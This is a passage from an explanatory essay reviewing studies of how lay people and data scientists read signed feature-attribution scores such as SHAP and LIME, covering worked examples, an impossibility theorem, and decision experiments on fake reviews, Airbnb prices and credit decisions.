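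The question was less fair for SHAP than for Occlusion-1. The healthy reference patient's risk of this cancer must have been very low, so the SHAP scores would sum to nearly the whole predicted risk. That makes "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature" a decent description of a SHAP score here, although the researchers counted it as wrong. It is wrong for Occlusion-1, because those scores can add up to far more than the predicted risk. The paper doesn't report which wrong options people chose, so some people who got the SHAP question wrong may have understood the score well enough to use it.

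Participants also rated how well they understood each explanation, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Medical students | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

Switching from a SHAP chart to an Occlusion-1 chart made no difference to how well the public felt they understood the explanation, but people who got the same Occlusion-1 scores as text rated their understanding about a point higher. Students felt they understood the Occlusion-1 chart just as well as the text. They rated both higher than the SHAP chart, but only the text's advantage was statistically significant. The evidence that format matters more than method therefore comes mainly from the public's ratings.

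No participants saw SHAP scores as text, because Rago and colleagues doubted that a short text could represent SHAP faithfully. But a sentence such as "difficulty swallowing accounts for 12 points of the gap between this patient's risk and a healthy person's" (the 12 is invented) would be no less faithful than the chart, since both omit the averaging over combinations. Without a text version, we can't tell whether text would help readers with SHAP as much as it seems to help them with Occlusion-1.

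People's ratings of their own understanding are again a poor guide to how well they understand. In the 2025 study of obesity and reoffending, these ratings had no correlation with precision or recall. Rago and colleagues pooled charts and text when they analysed the question about what the percentages meant, so their results don't show whether the people who felt better informed by the text were also better at answering it.

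### Do people share out credit as SHAP does?

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 experiment suggested that people who don't know the definition of a SHAP score may still share out credit as SHAP does. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg and colleagues extended it with 33 online workers in the United States, who divided a similar "sickness score" between fever, cough and headache. There were four versions of the score. In each, fever and cough added 2 points apiece and headache added nothing. Three of the versions also had a 6-point bonus:

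| Version | When the bonus applies | Score with cough only | Score with fever and cough | Shapley value of each, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both symptoms | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| OR | at least one | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| XOR | exactly one | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| SUM | never | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The Shapley values here compare the patient with someone who has no symptoms. In the OR version, whichever symptom comes first adds 8 points and the second adds 2, so each gets 5 on average. In the XOR version, the first adds 8 and the second takes away 4, so each gets 2 on average.

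Participants divided the score for three patients in each version: one with only a headache, one with a cough and a headache, and one with all three symptoms. The most common answer matched the Shapley values in all 12 cases. The older shortcut for trees, which credits features in the order the tree tests them, gave a different answer in several cases, so the experiment is reasonable evidence for preferring SHAP to that shortcut.

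It is weaker evidence that people think in Shapley values. Fever and cough play identical roles in every version, so anyone who splits the score evenly between the symptoms that count gets all 12 cases right, without averaging over any orders. The loan model would be a better test. It would show whether people split the 10-point bonus evenly between income and long employment, as SHAP does, or give income more of it because income already adds 30 points. The "consensus" was also only the most popular answer to each case, which a minority of the 33 people could have given.

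The instructions also favoured SHAP, because asking participants to share out a score suggests that the parts should add up to it. Occlusion-1 would give fever and cough 8 points each in the AND version, which adds up to 16 for a score of 10. In the XOR version it would give each −4, because removing either symptom raises the score from 4 to 8. These are sensible measures of how the score would change if one symptom went away, but participants weren't asked about that.

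As in the 2017 experiment, participants knew the rules of the score and had no chart to read. Someone with a SHAP chart of an unfamiliar model sees only the shares and can't work out the rules from them, even with good intuitions about credit, because different rules can produce the same shares. A patient with both symptoms gets 5 points for fever and 5 for cough in both the AND and OR versions, so the two charts would be identical. But curing the cough would cut the score from 10 to 2 in the AND version and only to 8 in the OR version.

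## What do readers infer that the scores do not say?

A SHAP score compares a feature's actual value with a reference, so it doesn't show what the model would do with a different value. Yet many readers take a positive score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. In the house-price study by Collaris and colleagues, 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall when a feature increased.

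Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, for example that more crime must mean a lower price. That may be true of houses, but the model participants were asked about could have learned something else. The 91% includes everyone who chose a direction, whether or not it matched the sign of the score, so some participants may have used the chart to answer while others ignored it. Coded feature names, like those Jalali and colleagues used, would help to distinguish these two groups.

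### Why a positive score doesn't mean that more is better

Suppose a model rates wines by their sweetness x, using the formula

f(x) = −(x − 5)²

A wine with a sweetness of 5 gets the best possible rating, 0, and the rating falls as sweetness moves away from 5 in either direction. The reference is a wine with no sweetness, which is rated −25. Because sweetness is the only feature, its SHAP score is the wine's rating minus the reference rating.

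| Sweetness | Rating | SHAP score | Rating if sweetness rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | +21 | −1 (better) |
| 7 | −4 | +21 | −9 (worse) |
| 10 | −25 | 0 | −36 (worse) |

The first two wines have the same score, but more sweetness would raise one wine's rating and lower the other's. The third wine's score is zero, although its rating is the most sensitive of the three to a change in sweetness. People misread zeros in practice too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

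A negative score can be just as misleading, even in a linear model. The applicant's income of 3,000 scored −10 against a background mean of 4,000. A raise of 500 would add 5 points to the applicant's total, but income's score would still be negative, at −5.

For a linear model, readers who know the reference value can work out whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. If the reference is the average income, a negative score means that more income would raise the output for someone below the average and lower it for someone above. This also works for a curve if the feature contributes separately from the others and the output only rises or only falls as the feature increases. For an on/off feature that doesn't interact with others, the sign is enough. If debt lowers the model's output for the loan applicant by 20 points, paying it off would raise the output by 20.

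A LIME coefficient is a better guide to small changes, if the user has switched off the ranges. For the wine with a sweetness of 7, samples spread evenly on both sides give a slope of −4, which correctly suggests that a little more sweetness would lower the rating. Collaris and colleagues count this as an advantage of LIME over SHAP for readers who want to know what a small change would do. But the slope can mislead readers about large changes. Following it from 7 down to 2 suggests a gain of 20 points, when the rating falls from −4 to −9.

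### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such failures extend to every attribution method with two properties. The first is additivity, which they call completeness. The second, which they call linearity, requires that when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. LIME lacks additivity, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

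The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The reference data include values outside the range of changes that the reader is asking about. If the question is about raises of up to $5,000, some of the background applicants must have incomes further away than that.
- The model could be any member of a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way further off. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

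Now suppose that someone uses only an applicant's SHAP score for income to decide whether a raise would help or hurt. Let sensitivity be the chance that the person's rule detects a model in which the raise hurts, and specificity the chance that it recognises a model in which the raise helps, each taken for the least favourable model. Then, for any rule,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "it helps" gives 0 + 1. Both add up to 1, so no rule based on the score is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

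Two small models show how this can happen:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 (reference) | 40 | 40 |
| $45,000 | 55 | 65 |
| $50,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 |
| $55,000 | 65 | 55 |

Income scores +20 in both models, but a raise of $5,000 helps in model A and hurts in model B. Conversely, if model A gave 70 points at $30,000 and stayed the same near $50,000, income would score −10, although a raise would help as much as before. The general proof uses the same method to show that, whatever the model does near the applicant, changing it elsewhere can produce any score.

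The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on the scores alone. It doesn't show that the sign is wrong half the time for the models people actually use, because a rule fails this test if it fails for even one model in the family. Bilodeau and colleagues address this by also looking at averages. In one family of very simple models,

f(x) = ax² − x

where a is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Take the case x = 1 and reference values that average 0 and have a mean square of 0.6. The SHAP score is then 0.4a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.5, while the slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. The score has the wrong sign for every a in between, or about 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for models of this kind at a quarter or more. (It can be lower if the reference values don't average zero.)

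They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three sets of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the output was higher after an increase or after a decrease. SHAP predicted this little better than guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

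The SHAP result is partly due to how the experiment used the scores. Its rule took a high score to mean "increase this feature", without checking whether the feature's value was above or below the reference. Even for a perfectly linear model, this rule would be right only about half the time if half of the values were below average. The experiment is good evidence against the simple reading that lay users tend to adopt, but it understates what a careful reader could learn from a SHAP score. The version of LIME in the experiment fitted slopes to samples drawn close to each case. The default software uses ranges and a wide kernel, and might do worse.

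### Ways around the theorem

The most direct way to find out what a change would do is to make it and run the model again. A bank that wants to know how its model would treat an applicant who earned $5,000 more needs only one extra run. Checking a whole range of changes takes more runs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five runs with random changes would detect such an effect about 92% of the time. For ten features changed together, they estimate that a detection rate above 90% would take roughly 20,000 runs. Most people who receive an explanation can't run the model, so the provider would have to do this for them.

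Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient at the case can perfectly distinguish models that respond to the feature from models that hardly do. How small the change must be depends on the model, and it may be too small to be useful. A loan applicant, for example, rarely cares about the effect of an extra dollar of income.

Another option is to show many SHAP scores instead of one. A dependence plot has a feature's value on one axis and its SHAP score on the other, with a dot for each case. Günther and colleagues explain that in an additive model, where each feature contributes separately, the dots lie on a single curve that matches how the prediction changes with the feature. A plot for the wine model would rise until a sweetness of 5 and then fall, so a reader could see that making the wine at 7 sweeter would lower its prediction.

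Joint effects can make even this plot misleading. Suppose a model predicts heart disease from age and angina (chest pain), and the four kinds of patient are equally common in the background data:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Score for age | Score for angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| younger, no angina | 10 | −7 | −12 |
| older, no angina | 30 | +7 | −6 |
| younger, angina | 40 | −1 | +12 |
| older, angina | 36 | +1 | +6 |

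Older patients have higher age scores whether or not they have angina, so a dependence plot for age slopes upwards. But for a patient with angina, growing older lowers the predicted risk from 40 to 36. The age score rises by 2 and the angina score falls by 6, but the plot shows only the change in the age score. Günther and colleagues found a real case like this in a heart-disease model. Age scores rose with age among a patient and the 50 most similar patients, but that patient's predicted risk fell when the researchers increased only the patient's age.

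*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups instead. The loan model suggests why groups can help. An applicant who loses long employment loses the whole 10-point joint bonus, although the SHAP score for long employment is only 5. A separate score for the pair, which Tree SHAP can provide, would make this clear.

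### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an explanation card to SHAP scores, which states in plain language what readers may and may not conclude. They imagine a doctor whose 43-year-old patient has a score of −0.22 for age, and list three conclusions that the doctor might wrongly draw:

- **Stability:** similar patients of a similar age have similar scores.
- **Extrapolation:** a 53-year-old has a score of zero, so this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
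- **Monotonicity:** the scores in the plot rise with age, so the predicted risk rises with age.

The first inference holds only if the model is stable for inputs close to the patient's, and the other two are guaranteed to hold only for additive models. A footnote adds a causal inference, that SHAP scores show how things work in the world and not just in the model.

Rerunning the model with one feature changed shows how the score responds, but it may not predict what would happen to the applicant, because changing that feature in real life can cause others to change. An applicant with debt and long employment but no high income, (0,1,1), scores 20. Changing only income raises the score to 60. But if the applicant has to change jobs to earn more, they no longer have long employment, and the score is 50.

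To make a card, the provider picks a region around the patient, such as the box that contains the 50 most similar patients. The card shows the age scores of everyone in the region and a curve fitted to them. The provider then varies each of these patients' ages, records how the prediction changes, and draws dotted lines at the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the curve to estimate how a different age would change the prediction. The card carries a warning that the plot doesn't reflect the model's behaviour if they are far apart. In the angina example, the card would show that growing older can lower or raise the risk, with changes ranging from −4 to +20.

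Providers can look for regions where the card is likely to work. Günther and colleagues proved that an additive model can approximate the real one in a region if each feature's score varies little among patients there with the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for each of d features, the mean squared error is at most d²ε. With 10 features and a variance of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which means a typical error of up to 0.1 in the predicted score. The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added, since doubling their number quadruples the bound.

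The cards seem sensible, mainly because they leave the checking to the provider, the one who can run the model. Günther and colleagues support the cards with proofs, examples and a legal analysis, but do not test how people read them. A doctor could easily look at the rising curve and ignore the dotted lines.

### What people add to an unsigned chart

People also draw conclusions about direction from charts that don't show any. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease. One was a bar chart of unsigned global importance scores, with a note explaining that a higher value meant a more important factor.

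For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. For the bar chart, one statement described something it showed, for example that glucose was the most important factor, and 68% of participants judged it correctly. The other was about direction, for example that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. This was impossible to infer because the bars had no signs, but the regression results imply that only about 20% of participants recognised that, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the three answers at random.

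Participants who wrongly judged the direction statement true or false were also more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't tell. Across the four kinds of explanation, people tended to make more unsupported inferences from the ones they found easy to understand.

"Impossible to infer" is a strict standard, however. Most people know that a high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, and the model may well have learned the same thing. Many participants could therefore have been right about the model and wrong only in thinking that the chart showed this. This mistake does little harm when the model matches common sense, but people often want an explanation to find out whether it does.

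About half of the participants saw a chart for a logistic regression, with bars showing the absolute values of its coefficients. In such a model, raising a feature always moves the predicted risk in the direction of its coefficient's sign, so signed bars would have shown readers the direction they were guessing at. The other half saw a chart for a decision tree, where a feature can raise the risk in one branch and lower it in another, so a single sign might not have been enough to show the direction.

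People did much better with another of the four explanations, which was designed for questions about change. It mapped how the prediction varied with two features while the others stayed fixed. When Xuan and colleagues asked what would happen if these features' values changed, 85% of participants answered correctly. But people over-read this map too, and many took its two features to be the most important ones in the model.

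Xuan and colleagues doubt that listing an explanation's limits is enough, because there are too many to list and readers may not know how to apply them. They suggest combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as the map and the importance chart, but they didn't test a combination.

### Data scientists also expect too much

Dennis Collaris and Hilde Weerts interviewed data scientists for a 2022 study and found that many, despite their technical training, had expectations of local scores that didn't match what the methods compute. Collaris and Weerts describe the study in *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article on Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology.

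The confusion was between two kinds of method that are both called "feature importance". Gradient methods measure how the prediction changes when a feature changes very slightly. Ablation methods remove the feature, for example by replacing a person's age of 25 with every other possible age and averaging the change in the prediction. Weerts points out that ablation methods can show that being 25 matters, but not what would happen if the person were a little older.

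Some of the interviewees expected a score to combine both kinds of information, but one number can't do that. For the wine with a sweetness of 7, the gradient is −4 and the SHAP score is +21, and both are correct. A data scientist who read the +21 as a gradient would make the wine sweeter, which would lower its rating.

Collaris and Weerts partly blame convenient software, since a data scientist can import a popular package and get a plausible chart without learning what the numbers mean. The interviews show that experts make these mistakes, but Cursor gives no figures for how common each one was.

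### Would unsigned scores cause fewer errors?

No study seems to have compared what people infer from signed and unsigned scores about the effect of changing one feature. Xuan and colleagues showed people only unsigned scores, and Collaris and colleagues showed only signed ones. Rawshan and colleagues tested both, but they asked people to predict the model's output for complete cases, not what would happen if one feature changed. Comparing the 91% from the house-price study with the roughly 80% implied by the disease-risk study doesn't answer the question either, because the two studies used different models, questions and answer options.

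When the features are familiar, unsigned scores probably lead to different errors rather than fewer. A reader who sees a long unsigned bar for crime will assume that crime lowers house prices, and will assume it more confidently if the bar is negative. With unfamiliar features, unsigned scores might lead to fewer errors. Someone who sees an unsigned bar for hillshade has little reason to guess a direction and may admit to not knowing, whereas someone who sees a plus sign may conclude that more hillshade would raise the output.

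An experiment could test this by showing the same SHAP scores to two groups, with signs for one and without signs for the other. Half of the participants would see real feature names and the rest would see codes, and everyone would be asked how the model's output would change if a feature increased. For some features, the sign of the score should be the opposite of the effect of an increase, as with income for the applicant who earned 3,000. A third group could see signed scores with the reference value beside each feature, to test whether people can work out the right direction when they have the information they need.

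## Does showing direction lead to better decisions?

Showing direction can improve decisions, but the best evidence comes from an experiment in which the signs also gave people a good idea of the model's prediction. There is little evidence that signs help people who can already see the prediction.

A person can read an explanation correctly and still make a bad decision. In forward simulation, if someone works out from the signed scores that the bank's model approves an applicant, their answer is correct even if the applicant later fails to repay. In a decision test, the correct answer depends on whether the applicant repays, so agreeing with the model is correct only when the model is.

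For a choice between two answers,

accuracy = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)c

where p is the model's accuracy, u is the share of its correct predictions that the person overrides, and c is the share of its wrong predictions that the person overrides. With a model that is right 86% of the time, someone who always follows it is also right 86% of the time. Someone who overrides half of its wrong predictions and 10% of its correct ones is right only 84% of the time. To do better than this model, a person must be at least six times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a correct one. Over-reliance means that c is too low.

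Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who has the model's prediction and all the features and knows exactly how these relate to the outcome. The software calculates the explanation from the features and the prediction, so the explanation contains no further information about the case. It can still help real readers by drawing attention to something they would have missed. Whether showing a sign helps in this way depends on what else is on the screen and what the reader already knows.

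### Red and green words in hotel reviews

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had only imagined a stay. The model, a linear classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word, classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly. One kind of explanation used shades of blue to mark the ten words with the largest weights. Another marked the same words in green if they pointed to a genuine review and red if they pointed to a fake one. In both, darker shades meant larger weights.

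The main comparison involved 480 online workers in the United States, 80 in each of six groups, who judged 20 reviews each. People without help were right about 60% of the time, and people shown red and green words were right about 70% of the time. Blue words gave no significant improvement over no help (p = 0.67). People did significantly better with red and green words than with blue words (p < 0.001), and since only the colours differed, this improvement came from showing the sign.

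Everyone had first studied written guidelines and ten example reviews with red and green words. The people who then saw blue words may have remembered some of the directions, but evidently not enough to help. In a separate experiment, where nobody had help during the test, several kinds of training also raised accuracy to only about 60%.

It is hard to guess whether a word points to a fake or a genuine review. "Chicago" points to a fake one, apparently because people who make up a stay name the city instead of specific places. A reader who sees "Chicago" in blue has little reason to connect it with fake reviews.

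But the colours also reveal much of the model's answer, as the two bar colours do in Rawshan and colleagues' wine task. A person who followed the colours on 40% of the reviews and judged the rest unaided would be right about 70% of the time, without understanding anything about fake reviews. Adding the model's predicted label to the coloured words brought no significant further gain, as we would expect if the colours already gave people most of that information.

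The improvement still has value, since people spotted more fake reviews. But the bank in our example already shows applicants its decision, so it shouldn't expect a similar gain from adding signs.

The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance. Participants who saw predicted labels trusted the correct ones more than the incorrect ones, but neither of the two groups that differed only in colour saw a label. We therefore can't tell whether signs make people more willing to follow a wrong prediction.

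Lai and colleagues also compared signed and unsigned explanations of BERT, a neural network for text, in an experiment with another 480 people. Signed LIME scores led to better decisions than unsigned attention scores, which measure how much weight the network puts on each word. This is weaker evidence about signs because the two methods also highlighted different words. People made even better decisions with the signed weights of the simple linear model, although BERT was more accurate, at 90.9%. This may be because each word has the same colour in every review under the linear model, which makes the colours easier to learn.

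People who knew a word's direction still didn't know why the word mattered. In interviews with 16 engineering graduate students, most of them in computer science, all 12 who had studied example reviews were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake or genuine review.

### When people can already see the prediction

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared unsigned feature importance with signed feature contributions in a setting closer to how people use such software. For each of 32 cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final choice. In one experiment, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 participants predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation based on examples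 and included a control group with no explanation.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* tested whether explanations helped people understand the model better, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it more when it was right than when it was wrong. In the experiment on reoffending, signed contributions met more of these criteria than the other explanations. In the forest experiment, many of the explanations met none of them. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forests.

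Domain knowledge may explain the difference. Most people will suspect a mistake if a chart shows that a long criminal record lowered a defendant's predicted risk, but they can't tell whether it makes sense for hillshade to count towards spruce.

By contrast, when Rawshan and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output, signs helped most with the unfamiliar forest features. Wang and Yin's participants already had the model's answer and had to judge whether to believe it, which takes some knowledge of the subject. The fake-review experiment also fits this account. Its participants knew little about the relevant patterns, but they gained from signs because the group with coloured words alone didn't see the prediction.

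Wang and Yin's comparison isolates the effect of the sign less well than the coloured words do. Feature importance usually means a ranking for the whole model, which stays the same for every defendant, while contributions change from case to case. The advantage of contributions could come from showing what mattered in each case rather than from their signs. An explanation can also meet more of the criteria without leading people to more correct decisions.

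*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that no type of explanation made people's decisions about reoffending better or worse when they used a model. Interactive explanations also didn't make people significantly less likely to agree with the model's wrong predictions.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) comes close to testing clipping when the prediction is visible. People judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, with the help of one-sided or two-sided explanations. The one-sided explanation covered only the label the model predicted, much as clipped scores show only the support for a prediction. The two-sided explanation covered both labels. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, the one-sided explanation raised accuracy by 1 percentage point for books and lowered it by 1 point for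 beer, while the two-sided explanation made no difference for books and lowered accuracy by 2 points for beer. Showing both sides therefore brought no benefit. But people can usually recognise a positive review unaided, so the explanations had little to add.

### Do random explanations work as well?

People may trust a model more simply because its prediction comes with a chart, so comparing an explanation with no explanation can be misleading. Comparing it with a placebo explanation, which looks real but contains random scores, helps separate this effect from the effect of the scores.

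Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, which included random highlighting as a placebo. Highlighting words according to their LIME scores raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about which reviews are fake, so most of the benefit seems to have come from something other than the scores. People may have followed the model's predictions more often, which would help when the model is much better at the task than they are.

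Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used a placebo in a different kind of decision. They showed 796 online workers bar charts for two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York, and asked which model would be more accurate in the real world. One model was worse because it was trained on listings in Los Angeles. Each person made ten choices.

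Some charts showed SHAP scores and others showed the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple linear models. The placebo charts showed random weights. The table gives the share of correct choices, and guessing would give 50%:

| Explanation | 19 features | 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

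With 19 features, SHAP beat the placebo by 3 points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people per group. With 27 features, SHAP beat it by 9 points, but people who saw the ridge weights did 13.5 points worse than those who saw random weights.

Dinu and colleagues suggest that people may have reached 60.2% with random weights, the placebo, by picking the model with the smaller error on the listing. This error was shown with each chart, although the instructions told people not to rely on it alone. Always picking the model with the smaller error would be right in five of ten cases with 19 features and six of ten with 27, which almost exactly matches the placebo results. Without the placebo, the 69.5% for SHAP would have looked like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing.

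No group saw the same SHAP scores without signs, so we can't tell from this experiment what the signs contributed. Choosing between two models, as a data scientist might, also calls for different judgements from deciding whether to accept a single prediction, which is the only one of these tasks a loan applicant would face.

### Signed explanations of credit decisions

The largest recent trial tested 8,860 adults in the United Kingdom. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) report it in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial services. They asked participants to imagine that they had applied for a credit card. For each of five applications, participants read their profile and the lender's decision, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for correct answers.

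The control group saw a table of all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants but no labels for importance or direction. The other three groups saw only the features the algorithm had used, each labelled with its importance and direction. In the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), for example, a debt collection account is labelled "Most important" and "Decreased your likelihood of approval". These are signed explanations in words, much like the labels that Hadash and colleagues found easier to understand. One of the three groups also saw the averages for past applicants, and another saw both the averages and the exact rule behind the decision.

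Two of the five decisions were correct, and at least 93% of people in every group accepted them. The other three were wrong refusals. In the first, the algorithm had used incorrect data. In the second, it had based its decision only on a debt collection account and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it had used several features but again left out a very high income.

| | Control | Signed | Signed + averages | Signed + averages + rule |
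|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted the incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the failure to use income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

(The last three columns give the difference from the control group in percentage points.)

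People with signed explanations knew more about what mattered to the algorithm and felt more confident, but this did not help them judge the model, and they made worse decisions.

The result is probably due to what the signed tables left out, rather than to the signs themselves. They omitted every feature that the algorithm had ignored, while the control table listed the £180,000 income next to an average of £43,166. Everyone could see the income in the profile, but only the control group could compare it with the average. A signed table could include such features with a row like "annual income: £180,000, no effect on this decision". Since no group saw importance without direction, the trial can't show whether removing the signs would have helped.

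The effect of the rule is easier to interpret, because one group saw the same table without it. Adding the rule reduced the share who challenged the reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule was sensible, which fits the results well. Signed scores might have a similar effect if readers only check that the bars add up to the decision.

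Showing signs made little difference for familiar features. On a question about direction, 86% of the control group answered correctly without having seen any directions, and the signed groups did at most 2 or 3 points better. Most people already know that lenders prefer applicants with a high income and few debts. (In the research note, this question is about debt collection accounts, but the wording in the annex is about income.)

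The overall scores also depend on how the researchers chose the cases. Three of the five decisions were wrong, so suspicious participants had an advantage. The groups differed very little on the correct decisions, so their overall scores would have been similar if the algorithm had usually been right. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it didn't match their own prediction of who would miss a payment. In the case that only half of the control group challenged, the applicant earned £280,000 but had recently paid late and was using 80% of the available credit, so a cautious lender might well have refused.

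### When a chart contradicts what people believe

Ngai, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, studied how 15 people used a program that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes. The program included a waterfall chart with the population average as the reference. Participants could also change a sample patient's age, weight and smoking status and see how the risk changed. Most had a background in science or technology, so they were not typical patients.

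Several participants found the waterfall chart hard to read, and one thought it would not help the average person. Participants also trusted the program less when it contradicted their expectations. One lowered the patient's weight and saw the risk go up. Another said that the lack of any effect from smoking "makes me less confident".

These participants used direction to judge the model, as people may have done in Wang and Yin's experiment on reoffending. Their doubts may have been justified, because the program changed the patient's weight but left cholesterol and other related measurements as they were. This can produce combinations of measurements unlike any in the training data, for which the model's predictions may be unreliable.

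People can't tell from a surprising sign alone whether the model is wrong or they are. Some of Ngai and colleagues' participants said they would look for information elsewhere, which seems sensible. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, so it shows how people react to an unexpected direction but not whether the reaction helps them.

### Why are the results so mixed?

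The clearest pattern is that signs help when they give people an answer they don't otherwise have. This explains why coloured words worked so well for fake reviews, where the model was right 86% of the time and people about 60%. According to Bansal and colleagues, earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the model alone was more accurate than either the person alone or the person and model together. In those conditions, anything that makes people follow the model more often, even a random chart, will raise their accuracy.

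The same effect does harm when the model is wrong. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) calls over-reliance a well-known pitfall of explanations and cites Wang and Yin's work as part of the evidence. Wang and Yin tested several explanations in two subject areas, so this is consistent with their favourable result for signed contributions. An average over all cases can hide over-reliance, so a trial should report people's accuracy separately for the model's correct and wrong predictions, as Belton and colleagues did.

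People seem to need enough domain knowledge to notice when a feature's sign looks wrong, but those who can already do the task well probably have little to gain from seeing it. Judging whether a beer review is positive is probably too easy for explanations to help, and identifying trees from hillshade images is probably too hard. Predicting reoffending may fall in between, though the evidence for this comes mostly from one experiment.

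The effort of reading a chart may also affect decisions, but there is less evidence for this. Participants in Ngai and colleagues' study said the waterfall chart took work to understand, and the placebo group in the Airbnb experiment seems to have used an easier number instead of the bars. None of these experiments varied how hard the signed scores were to read while keeping the scores the same, so we don't know how many poor decisions came from misreading the chart and how many from not really using it.
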